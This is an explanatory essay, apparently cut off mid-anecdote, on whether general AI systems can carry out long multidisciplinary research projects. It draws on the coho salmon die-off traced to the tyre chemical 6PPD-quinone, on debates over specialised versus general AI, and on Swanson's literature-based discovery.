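# Can general AI systems carry out long research projects that span several disciplines?

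## What is being claimed, and what would it take?

Scientists have used artificial intelligence for decades, mostly as programs that do one job. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers have also had general systems, which are built on models that work across many subjects and kinds of task. The same software can summarise a paper on fish disease, write a statistics script and suggest what to measure next. Some people who build or study these systems now claim that a general system could carry a research project from its opening question to a checked answer, even when the work runs for months and crosses several disciplines.

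To carry out a long research project across several disciplines, an AI system would need four separate abilities. It would have to connect results from different disciplines. It would have to keep the project's context, so that in month ten it could still use what it had established in month two and the reasons for it. It would also have to propose experiments worth running and coordinate the necessary tools, from databases to laboratory instruments. A system could be good at one of these and poor at the rest, so each needs its own evidence.

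### Who makes the claim

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google, 2025) starts from what it calls a "breadth and depth conundrum". Biomedicine demands increasingly narrow expertise, but major insights may still come from knowledge that connects fields. Its example is CRISPR gene editing, which drew on microbiology, genetics and molecular biology. According to the paper, general AI systems "might empower scientists in creatively traversing and expertly reasoning across disciplinary domains", and can "use tools to solve complex tasks over long time horizons". The system it presents has a more modest role. A scientist sets the goal and comments along the way, and the software returns hypotheses and experimental protocols for people to test. The paper states that it does not aim to automate science completely, and its tests are all in biomedicine.

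Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists*. They propose an "autonomous generalist scientist", a combination of AI software and robots "capable of autonomously managing the entire research lifecycle across diverse domains". It would review the literature, write the proposal, run the experiments, draft the manuscript and revise its own methods in response to feedback. They also set out a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, on which ChatGPT is at level 1, systems at level 4 need only minimal human guidance, and systems at level 5 need none. This is a design and a forecast, and they acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated a system that does autonomous research across fields in both the virtual and the physical world. Some of the obstacles they list are mundane, such as journals that require subscriptions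 and samples that somebody has to handle.

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, writes that "AI has already become a significant participant in scientific research and discovery", and that the human part can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. He also lists fabricated output, opacity and the continuing need for human oversight among the limits. Some of the disagreement over whether AI "can do research" probably arises because people have different versions of the claim in mind.

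### What such a system consists of

A general AI system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, the model takes in text and gives back text. It cannot open a database or weigh a sample, and it does not retain earlier exchanges, so their text has to be included with each new question.

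A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. Even a window that holds many papers will not hold several years of laboratory records.

A tool call is a structured request that lets the model do more than produce text, for instance by searching a chemical database for every compound with a certain formula. Ordinary software runs the search and puts the result into the context window. A model that works in a loop, acting, receiving the result and choosing the next action, is called an agent. The software around the model is called the harness. It passes on the tool calls, stores files, supplies instructions, applies checks, and often determines what stays in the context window when space runs out. A test score therefore measures the model and its harness together. Larger systems use several agents at once. Google's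 co-scientist, for example, has separate agents to generate, review, rank and refine hypotheses.

### The search for what was killing the coho

An investigation into salmon deaths around Seattle shows what these parts would have to accomplish. In the 1990s Seattle and neighbouring municipalities restored a number of urban streams, and from 1999 surveyors checked each autumn whether salmon were returning to spawn. Coho salmon did return, but many began to gape and swim erratically at the surface, and died within hours, the females still full of eggs. *Recurrent Die-Offs of Adult Coho Salmon Returning to Spawn in Puget Sound* (Scholz, Myers and colleagues, 2011) covers the problem from 2002 to 2009. In Longfellow Creek, which the researchers surveyed daily, between 60 and 100 per cent of each autumn's run died before spawning, compared with under 1 per cent in a comparison stream outside the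 city.

The usual explanations did not account for the deaths. The water was cool and rich in oxygen. The dying fish had infections, but no disease was unique to them. Common insecticides suppress a particular brain enzyme, but that enzyme was, if anything, slightly more active in the dying fish than in healthy spawners from the comparison stream. Metal in the gills and traces of petroleum hydrocarbons in the bile did stand out, and both pointed towards motor vehicles. A separate land-use analysis, *Landscape Ecotoxicology of Coho Salmon Spawner Mortality in Urban Streams*, found that the die-offs were associated with paved surfaces, local roads and commercial property.

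Attention then shifted from the fish and the stream to rain running off the roads, where metals and hydrocarbons were the obvious suspects. In autumn 2011, Spromberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Coho salmon spawner mortality in western US urban watersheds*, put healthy adult coho into artificial storm water containing these pollutants at or above the levels found in urban runoff. If the fish fell ill, the team could remove one component at a time until it found the cause. The fish did not develop the syndrome. The team also tested real runoff from a busy Seattle road, and runoff from all nine storms it sampled was lethal. Filtering the runoff through columns of sand, compost and bark prevented the deaths, so the region had a remedy but still did not know the cause.

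The next step needed chemists who could identify substances nobody had thought to look for. Edward Kolodziej's group in Tacoma used high-resolution mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of molecules precisely enough for an analyst to work out their formulas. *Using High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry to Identify Organic Contaminants Linked to Urban Stormwater* (Peter, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reports a chemical signature common to waters that killed coho. It resembled the mix of chemicals that water draws out of worn tyre tread. Meanwhile, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *What is killing the coho?*, Jenifer McIntyre, a toxicologist at Washington State University, was soaking ground-up tyres in water. Slides by Kolodziej, Tian and colleagues (2021) report that all 16 adult coho exposed to the tyre water died, while all 16 adult chum salmon, a close relative, survived.

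That left a liquid in which the instruments detected more than 2,000 chemical signals. *A ubiquitous tire rubber–derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers narrowed these down. They split the liquid by some chemical property, put young coho into each portion, kept the portion that killed them and split it again. Working out the procedure took more than two years. According to the slides, the number of signals in the lethal portion fell from 2,216 to 1,355, then to 659, 225, 26 and finally 4.

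At 225, they tried a shortcut by screening the lethal portion for known substances. Their lists covered 258 tyre compounds and some 30,000 pollutants, according to a case study by ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators. They identified eleven substances and exposed fish to commercial samples at about five times the estimated concentration, but no fish died. When the team isolated one dominant compound, with the formula C18H22N2O2, it did not appear in published work on tyre rubber or polluted streams. Software compared its fragments with those of more than 15,000 candidate structures in one database and 17,000 in another, and found no match.

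Zhenyu Tian, the study's lead author, says in *CUW Research Identifies Salmon Killer* (McQuate, 2020) that for parts of 2019 the team feared it might never identify the compound. In December, he thought that it might form from a tyre ingredient. He searched a list of chemicals in tyre rubber again for near matches to the compound's formula, allowing the numbers of hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms to vary. One match was 6PPD (C18H24N2), an additive that protects tyres by reacting with ozone before the rubber does. Its crystals are purple, and the purified poison was pink-magenta. In 1983, rubber chemists had described a product of 6PPD and ozone with the same formula as the poison.

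The team exposed 6PPD to ozone and obtained a compound identical to the one from the tyres. Analysis at the University of Toronto showed that the rubber literature had given the wrong structure for this compound for nearly forty years. It was 6PPD-quinone, and it killed young coho within five hours. Half of them died at 0.79 micrograms per litre. The team had estimated almost the same value (0.82) from whole runoff and tyre water, so the compound could account for most of the mixture's toxicity. The team then checked stored extracts from earlier sampling and found 6PPD-quinone in all 18 samples of road runoff from Seattle and Los Angeles. *Science* published the result online on 3 December 2020, some 21 years after the first surveys.

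### What the search demanded

Connecting the disciplines meant linking a fish die-off to a paper on the industrial chemistry of rubber, which a salmon biologist would have had little reason to read. The chemical structure printed in that paper was wrong, so a system that found the paper and trusted it would have named the wrong molecule.

Keeping context was harder than storing a list of results. An early separation step had removed 6PPD from the liquid. Without a record of that step, the absence of 6PPD from the lethal portion would have looked like evidence against any link with it. Other records were out of date. In 2003 Scholz and colleagues kept 24 young coho in water from Longfellow Creek, and when all of them survived, concluded that the syndrome appeared to be specific to adults. Later experiments overturned that conclusion, and young coho became the test animal for the chemical search.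 A project memory that kept the 2003 conclusion without the circumstances behind it would have ruled out testing on young coho, the method that led to the chemical's identification.

There were always plenty of plausible explanations, including the eleven known chemicals, the metals and the hydrocarbons. The useful experiments, such as the one pairing artificial and real runoff, moved the work forward even when the favourite explanation failed. Testing was also demanding, because every lethal portion had to be confirmed on live fish.

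The team used separation columns, mass spectrometers, fish tanks, chemical databases, an ozone generator and a laboratory in another country. The researchers could not choose the next chemical separation until they saw whether the fish tested after the last one survived. An AI system can search a database through a tool call, but it would depend on people or robots to work in the streams and the hatchery and to collect water, as volunteers did when they saw a salmon die.

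The research question changed repeatedly, which affected all four abilities. It was first what was wrong with the streams, then what was in the runoff, then which tyre chemical was responsible, and finally what that chemical had been before it reacted with ozone. Nobody could have asked the last question in 1999. A test that gives a system a well-formed question leaves out the work of reformulating it as the research proceeds.

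### Breadth of knowledge and length of work

Wide knowledge is easily confused with the ability to finish a long project, but they are different. The coho search needed both, mostly at different times. Eight years of stream surveys, then two years of splitting and testing, required persistence and careful records more than wide reading. The idea that led to 6PPD depended more on wide knowledge, because it combined environmental chemistry with tyre manufacture, and the search that followed only required going through a list.

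Tests of AI systems also measure breadth and task length separately. Jedlička cites *Humanity's Last Exam*, which measures breadth with 2,500 self-contained, expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. He treats the length of task that a system can complete as a separate measure. This is often expressed as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system finishes at a stated success rate. Progress on that measure has been clearest in software engineering. A high exam score is therefore little evidence of whether a system could have kept the coho records in order for two years. Similarly, being able to work on one codebase for days does not show that a system knows what a tyre additive does.

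### Three grades of evidence

Reports of AI in research range from a single striking success to large controlled tests, and three grades help to keep them apart.

The lowest grade is *shown once*, which means that a system did what is claimed in at least one documented case. A real case may still reveal little about how often the system would succeed again, especially if the developer picked it from many attempts. *Reliable over many trials* requires a stated number of attempts, a count of the failures, and disclosure of any human corrections. In the coho work, the evidence that tyre water kills the fish met this standard. Across 27 separate exposures, the water killed 98.5 per cent of 135 young fish, while all 125 fish in the control groups survived.

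A result is *confirmed by outsiders* when people independent of the developer have repeated the work or checked the answer by their own means. Checks by the developer's research partners are a borderline case. Gottweis and colleagues describe the laboratory checks of their system's hypotheses as external and independent, but their co-authors include university biologists. Such checks are stronger evidence than a company's internal tests but weaker than checks by people with no connection to the developer.

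If an independent laboratory verifies one hypothesis from an AI system, that hypothesis is sound, but the system's success rate is still unknown. A sound finding can also include inaccurate numbers. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* recounts that Tian's team lowered its estimate of the lethal concentration of 6PPD-quinone for coho from 0.79 to 0.095 micrograms per litre once manufacturers sold reference samples. The team had identified the right compound but had underestimated its toxicity about eightfold.

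## Why might a general system do better than a set of specialised tools?

Biologists, toxicologists and chemists spent two decades looking for what killed the coho salmon, and one of the facts they needed was in the literature on rubber manufacture. People who expect general AI systems to be good at research often have this kind of problem in mind. They argue that knowledge has grown beyond what one person can master, so researchers specialise and have to form teams for work that crosses their fields. Teams lose time and information whenever work passes from one member to another. In their view, a single system that knew all the fields would lose less because it would have fewer handovers.

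Economists have measured the growth of specialisation and of teams. The losses inside teams are much harder to measure. Most of the disagreement is about whether conclusions drawn from human teams also apply to AI systems.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that knowledge can't be transferred as easily as a machine, because everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for invention, or learn a narrower field, which means they need colleagues. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world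 who did.

To find out whether this was a general pattern, Jones used records of 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. To measure specialisation, he counted how often inventors who worked alone switched fields between consecutive patents. These switches became rarer, at a rate he interprets as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation per decade. The average age at first patent also rose, by 0.66 years per decade. The age figures are the weakest of the three, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample.

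He also compared fields, measuring the knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the ones those cited in turn, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. The age at first patent varied little between fields, however, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

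Jones's mathematical model offers an explanation. Let *D* be the depth of knowledge in a field and *b* the breadth of it that a person learns. The amount to learn is then *b* × *D*, and the cost of an education rises with that amount. People move between fields until expected incomes even out, at which point they are willing to put the same total effort into learning a deep field as a shallow one. Someone in a field twice as deep can therefore cover only half the breadth. As a result, people in deep fields study no longer than others, but they know a narrower part of their subject and work in larger teams. Jones also assumes that people with broader knowledge have ideas more often, so narrowing makes each inventor less productive, other things being equal.

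Patents are only a rough guide to scientific research, and these figures stop in 1999. Teams could also have grown because equipment became more complicated, or because employers became more willing to name people as inventors. But Jones found the same upward trend under every type of patent owner, including companies and governments, so a change of habit in one kind of institution is unlikely to explain it.

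Later debate has been more about economic growth than about team size. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes an estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, and discusses Jones's theory as one possible reason. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that explanation. Perhaps new ideas face more obstacles on their way to becoming products, or scientific institutions waste the extra money they receive. Neither possibility would contradict Jones's findings on teams and specialisation, but both matter for AI. If badly designed institutions are holding research back, a system that knows every field will help less than Jones's theory implies.

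### What teams lose

Larger teams are harder to coordinate partly because more pairs of people may need to talk. In a team of *n* specialists, each has *n* − 1 possible partners, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of conversations that might be necessary.

This is the number of possible conversations, and a sensible team does not have all of them. If one of the ten acts as coordinator and the others report only to her, 9 links are enough. The patent teams in Jones's data were also small. Two inventors have one link and three have three, which is manageable. The problem becomes serious in large projects. A coordinator can reduce the number of links, but she then has to understand nine other people's work well enough to see when a result in one field matters in another.

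Jones's data show that teams grew, but not how much they lost by growing. The coho search suggests that these losses can be real, since the researchers took years to connect a poison in storm water with a known reaction in rubber chemistry. It also suggests a limit to the argument, because even a team with perfect communication would have had to wait for the tests on live fish.

An AI system does not have the human limits that Jones describes. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that people spend millions of person-years every year learning elementary mathematics, because each child has to start from scratch. Once a machine has learned a skill, its developers can copy it as easily as downloading a file. They can also pool the experience of thousands of machines to train the next version. If people specialise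 only because learning is slow and can't be copied, there seems to be little reason for an AI system to specialise.

### The case for many bounded services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, nevertheless favours specialisation. He argues that a large collection of AI services, each with a defined task, could do anything a single general agent could. He calls this collection *comprehensive AI services*. Some services would coordinate others, and some would build new ones for tasks that no existing service could handle.

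Drexler's main argument is that a single system would still need a division of labour. A company that builds and runs chemical plants needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering and financial management, but most of what the chemists know is of no use to the accountants. Drexler thinks that one system doing all of this would have to reproduce the separate departments inside itself, where outsiders could not easily see how they worked. His example is a translation model from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each piece of a sentence to a few of them. The networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of language, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

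If Drexler is right, when one model replaces ten specialists, some of the 45 links between the specialists move inside the model, where passing information is easy but checking it is difficult.

Separate services also allow independent checks. Developers can give the same problem to several systems, compare the answers and have another system look for faults. A model that reviews its own work may well repeat its mistakes. In the coho search, an analysis at another university found the error in the rubber literature.

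Drexler applies the argument to biomedical research. Even a single diagnostic test or treatment draws on many kinds of expertise, and he finds it hard to imagine developers training one system on the whole of medicine as if it were a single task. He expects different systems to do the technical and managerial work, while people continue to oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment of patients.

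In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and he doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would bring any compelling advantage. General language models have since weakened part of the case for specialised tools by showing that broad systems are practical, although that does not prove that a collection of narrower ones would do worse.

A bounded service, in Drexler's sense, has a limited task but may know as much as its developers like. Translation, for example, has a clear beginning and end, but a translator does better work if it knows some history, psychology and chemistry. Drexler's criticism is aimed mainly at self-improving agents with broad goals of their own, so a general language model that answers a researcher's questions would fit well into his scheme.

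Matching each task to the right service is a harder problem for the scheme. Drexler suggests giving every task and every service a position in a mathematical space, so that similar ones lie close together and the system can pick the service nearest to the task. An empty region would mean that somebody needs to develop a new service. This seems workable when people can describe what they want. But in 2011 the coho researchers could not have asked for a tool to find the products of tyre additives that had reacted with ozone, because they did not yet know they were looking for them. A service that builds new services would also have needed a description of what to find.

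### Tools under human control

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is the best evidence of how far one specialised tool can go. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker for protein design and structure prediction (Manyika, 2026, *Introductory Notes*).

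AlphaFold also took little computation by the standards of general models. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre puts the figure at one hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, the general model it released in 2023. A general system is not necessarily better than a narrow one at a given task, even when it uses far more computation.

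But AlphaFold was built for a well-defined problem. It could learn from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and researchers could check its predictions against new experiments. Researchers still have to choose which proteins are worth studying. Similarly, the coho chemists' structure-matching software could not have produced the idea of looking for a parent chemical, which Zhenyu Tian eventually had. AlphaFold is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that broader systems always do better, but it is much weaker evidence about whole investigations.

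In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) points to such tools in arguing against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that combines great autonomy, generality and capability. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead, which lacks at least one of the three or has it only to a limited degree. He thinks physics does not need an artificial nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones who would be glad of better tools. For broader work, he proposes combining AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can follow, and he cites Drexler's services as a model. He made a similar case in May 2026 on *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which he runs.

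Aguirre accepts that, with tools instead of AGI, cures for some diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", and that composite systems might need more engineering. He thinks the delay is worth it because he regards uncontrolled AGI as extremely dangerous. His argument could therefore be right even if a general agent were the better researcher.

For any system that acts on its own, he also wants a figure for the probability that it will exceed its limits and a good reason to believe that figure. A mathematical proof about the software could provide this, but he says such proofs are currently feasible only for short programs and simple properties.

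Aguirre concedes in his footnotes that driving a car safely, though it looks like a narrow task, takes a great deal of general knowledge about the world. He also imagines developers spending half their computing budget on general training and half on a few specialities. The resulting system would be exceptionally skilled in those specialities and reasonably competent elsewhere, which a collection of narrow tools would not be.

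Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, is more concerned about autonomy than about breadth. In 2025 he and his co-authors proposed a *Scientist AI*, which would explain what it observes without acting on the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would include estimates of their uncertainty. Bengio has since founded an organisation called LawZero, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that it had appointed a board and an advisory council to guide his research.

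A Scientist AI could know as much about rubber as about fish. Given the right data, it might have estimated the probability that the poison killing coho salmon came from a tyre additive. People or separate software would still have to keep the records, operate the instruments and decide what to do next.

Research consists largely of decisions about what to do next. A scientist could ask the system which of five experiments would be most informative, run that experiment, report the result and ask again. After a hundred rounds, they would have done much the same work as an agent, but with a person approving every step. How much this slows the research depends on how long each experiment takes. In the coho work, each round meant exposing live fish, so a short wait for approval would hardly have mattered. In a computational project where an experiment takes seconds, waiting for people could take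 up most of the time.

### A general model that directs specialised tools

A middle position is to have a general model coordinate specialised tools while people keep the most important decisions. Kevin Yager, of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes an ambitious version in *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024). He uses *exocortex* to mean an artificial extension of a person's thinking. A swarm of AI agents would work for a single researcher, with some running instruments, others organising data, and others reading the literature and suggesting ideas. The agents would message each other and bring only the most valuable ideas and important decisions to the researcher.

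Following the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Yager compares the language model inside each agent to the kernel of an operating system, the part that gives programs access to files, memory and other resources. The model would take a fairly vague request, choose the documents or software it needed, and put the results into a form that people could use. Yager wants to keep the design of the agents separate from the way they exchange messages, so that if another group produced a better crystallography tool, a laboratory could add it by writing a small piece of connecting software.

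Laboratories already had some of the exocortex's components, including programs that choose the next measurement by themselves. These programs often use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the result of an untried measurement and the uncertainty of that estimate. A scientist normally starts and supervises such a program. In the exocortex, another agent could do this and also give the program initial expectations drawn from earlier papers.

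Communication links can multiply among tools as they do among members of a team. A director that controls ten tools needs only 10 links if the tools never communicate with each other. In Yager's design the agents do communicate, so eleven participants could have up to 55 links. Software can easily handle that many, but it is harder to ensure that information keeps its meaning when it passes from one agent to another.

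Yager gives an example from materials science. Suppose an experiment and a simulation both show how the size of a material's crystal grains changes with temperature. The experiment records temperature in kelvin, but the simulation uses a number without units, and usually nobody knows exactly how to convert between them. The two may also define grain size differently, for instance as an average over volume or over area. An agent that combines the two datasets can therefore get a wrong answer even if both are sound. A model with broad knowledge might recognise the problem, but it could not look up a conversion that nobody has worked out.

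Yager describes his proposal as "highly speculative". When he wrote it, agents based on language models were mostly prototypes. He noted that developers still had to make agents that could work alone even for short periods, then find ways to keep them running for longer, organise their communication and connect them usefully to a person. The paper is a plan for a system, so it cannot settle whether a general model with specialised tools does better research than the alternatives.

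### Does the breadth have to be in one model?

The coho search shows that an organisation can have the necessary breadth even when none of its members does, since no single person had to be an expert on salmon, mass spectrometry and tyre manufacture. But Tian did have to see the formula of the purified poison side by side with the similar formula of the tyre additive 6PPD.

A coordinator who worked only from summaries would probably have missed this. One group could have reported an unknown compound that was in none of its databases, and another could have reported that tyres contain additives against ozone. Both summaries would have been accurate, but neither would have included the resemblance between the formulas. Drexler argues that managing a project requires only a little of its specialists' knowledge. That is plausible for running a chemical plant, where the connections between departments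 are mostly known in advance, but less plausible for discovery, particularly of the unnoticed connections between two literatures that the information scientist Don Swanson looked for. A general model has an advantage here, provided that the relevant details from both fields are in its context window at the same time.

Measuring that advantage would require a direct comparison. Researchers would have to give a general system and a coordinated set of specialised systems the same investigations, with the same budget, instruments and human help. The general system would need to finish more of them correctly, but lose its lead when the researchers split the same model into separate agents that each saw only one field. Otherwise the lead might come mostly from a better model or harness rather than from breadth.

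Drexler's services would have to handle an investigation whose question keeps changing, without people redefining the task each time. Aguirre's case depends on how much longer the work takes when people lead it and use AI only as a tool, because that delay has to be tolerable. Bengio's system would have to give accurate probabilities for questions that nobody has answered yet, which is much harder to check than its performance on questions that already have answers.

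Researchers should compare an exocortex with its own general model working alone, with only a search engine and the ability to write programs. They should also compare it with an experienced scientist who has the same specialised tools but no AI director. If the scientist does just as well, most of the exocortex's success comes from its tools.

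## Can AI systems connect results from different disciplines?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a hypothesis, based entirely on reading, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. In this condition, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close, and the fingers turn white and numb. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to clump. Another set reported that people with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped readily. Swanson found no published work that connected the two.

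In a 1987 follow-up paper, Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and showed that their references did not reveal the connection, so a doctor could have followed every citation in one group without reaching the other. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". The hope that a widely read AI system could make discoveries is largely a hope that it would find more of these links.

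### How Swanson's method works

Swanson's procedure is now known as the A-B-C method. C is the problem, in this case Raynaud's. The researcher first searches the papers on C for bodily conditions that often appear with it, such as thick blood or clumping platelets. These are the B terms. For each B, a second search collects the substances and events known to change it, such as fish oil. These are the A terms. The researcher then discards every A that papers already mention together with C, because that connection isn't new. The remaining candidates can be ranked, for instance by the number of different Bs that link them to C. Finally, a person reads the papers behind the best candidates to see whether the chain makes sense. Someone who already suspects a link between A and C can start from both ends and look only for the Bs they share.

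The chain is a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself. Thick blood might be a result of the disease, in which case thinning it would not help. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or cause harm in another way that cancels the benefit. In the coho search, the metal in the gills correctly pointed to road traffic but did not cause the deaths.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, of Albany Medical College, tested fish oil. In a 1989 letter, Swanson welcomed their first results as support for his main point, that two literatures that don't refer to each other can together contain new knowledge. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the full report, covers 32 patients, whom the researchers randomly assigned to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They then used water baths as cold as 10°C and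 timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

The benefit was limited to patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own. Among those who had an attack in the first test, five of the 11 on fish oil could no longer be made to have one at a later visit, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma, did not improve in the same way. The trial therefore supported the hypothesis for one form of the condition, but the comparison included only 20 patients and had a p-value of 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance. Because the trial tested only one link, it also can't show how often the method finds correct ones.

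### Why most proposed links are false

A search like Swanson's produces many candidates. If a disease has 30 B terms and each has 100 known influences, there are up to 3,000 chains to consider, and most will not lead to a useful finding.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 links, of which 10 are true, and researchers have a fairly good check that passes 90 per cent of true links and 10 per cent of false ones. It would pass 9 of the 10 true links and 99 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of the 108 links that passed, about 8 per cent, would be true.

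In general, if *p* is the proportion of proposed links that are true, *s* the proportion of true ones that pass and *f* the proportion of false ones that pass, the share of passing links that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When true links are rare, *f* matters most. A check that passed every true link but still let through 10 per cent of the false ones would leave 10 true links among 109, which is hardly an improvement. Cutting the original check's *f* to 1 per cent would leave 9 true links and about 10 false ones, so nearly half would be true. Better proposals also help. If 100 of the 1,000 proposed links were true, half of those that passed the original check would be true.

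A second check with the same error rates would leave about 8 true links and 10 false ones if the two checks made their mistakes independently. That is unlikely when a language model rechecks its own proposal, or when the second check comes from another model trained on much the same text.

Language models could improve on Swanson's method at the proposal stage. A program that counts which words occur together cannot easily detect whether a substance raises or lowers something, or whether the experiment was on mice. A language model often can, so it should propose fewer absurd links. But it can also write a persuasive case for almost any link, which makes the proposals harder for people to check. In medicine, the final check is a trial. The fish-oil trial took 17 weeks to test one hypothesis, and a hospital could not run 108 such trials to find 9 treatments, so somebody has to choose which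 experiments are worth doing.

### Patel's question

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had more or less memorised all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom and that a cure for one might work for the other. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question in full. Patel's example is very close to what Swanson did with fish oil.

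Amodei replied, as the writer Noah Carl paraphrased him, that he wasn't sure but that scaling, meaning larger models with more data and computation, would change it. This was more a prediction than an explanation. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he found this less clear and relayed Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

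Other people think the cause may lie in how companies turn models into products. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a model not yet trained as an assistant produces something like a human stream of consciousness, full of quotations and sudden changes of subject. He finds it plausible that this stream would occasionally contain a good idea. On this view, training a model as an assistant may suppress the wandering that leads to unexpected links. A related suggestion is that chatbots work only when someone sends them a request, whereas a scientist may keep thinking about a problem in the bath.

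Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, is more pessimistic. According to a report on Slashdot, he thinks that models fill gaps between existing facts, and that the field is producing "overly compliant helpers". To make real breakthroughs, in his view, a system would have to question what it had learned and ask questions that nobody expected. His criticism applies more to developing new theories than to finding links like Swanson's, which lie between existing facts.

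Patel also slightly overrates people in the comparison, since they can miss connections that seem obvious once somebody has made them. Farmers practised selective breeding for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection, and generations of people looked at maps of the Atlantic without thinking of continental drift.

Models may also have produced a fair number of true connections that nobody could pick out from a much larger number of false ones. That would explain why progress came first in subjects where checking is quick and inexpensive, such as mathematics, where software can verify a proof, rather than in medicine, where it can't verify a cure. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credited the company's new model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By November, companies had announced solutions to some of the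 most famous problems in the subject, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the historian Mark Humphries, software can check this proof, but human experts do not yet understand it.

Models now appear to have made some discoveries, but these are mostly within mathematics. Patel asked why models did not notice connections between facts from separate places.

### What counts as a connection

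Whether a system has made a connection of the kind Patel wanted depends on how much of that connection was already published. The easiest case is *retrieval*, in which the system finds a source that states the link. A program that found the 1983 paper on 6PPD and ozone would have retrieved a known reaction, however useful that was to the coho researchers.

*Combination* is harder, because the system must draw an unpublished conclusion from published facts, as with the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. A system may also propose a *new mechanism*, an explanation that includes at least one step that no source contains and that therefore needs its own evidence.

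In practice, it can be difficult to tell a discovery from the retrieval of a known result. Somebody has to search the literature thoroughly, because a single obscure paper may already contain the apparent discovery. A new mechanism is also not always more valuable than a combination of existing results, since a combination that leads to a treatment is worth more than an original theory that is wrong.

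### The anonymous sketchbook

The best-documented recent example of combination comes from history. Humphries, who teaches at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it a problem he expected to be impossible. The problem, described in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026), was to identify the artist of an anonymous sketchbook in Yale University's Beinecke Library. The sketchbook records a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Drawings or watercolours appear on 34 of its 84 pages, but only three have dates, and the only handwriting is in short captions. Hundreds of boats travelled that route every year, so the artist could have been any of several thousand people. Humphries had come across the sketchbook in 2022 and spent many hours trying to identify the artist.

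Humphries gave the model images from the book and mentioned two people he had wondered about. Both were false leads, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*. The model rejected them and, after 22 minutes and one second, named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, the vicomte de Chabot. He was a minor aristocrat who had left France after the Revolution and become a British officer. Humphries had never heard of him and at first suspected the model had made up the answer.

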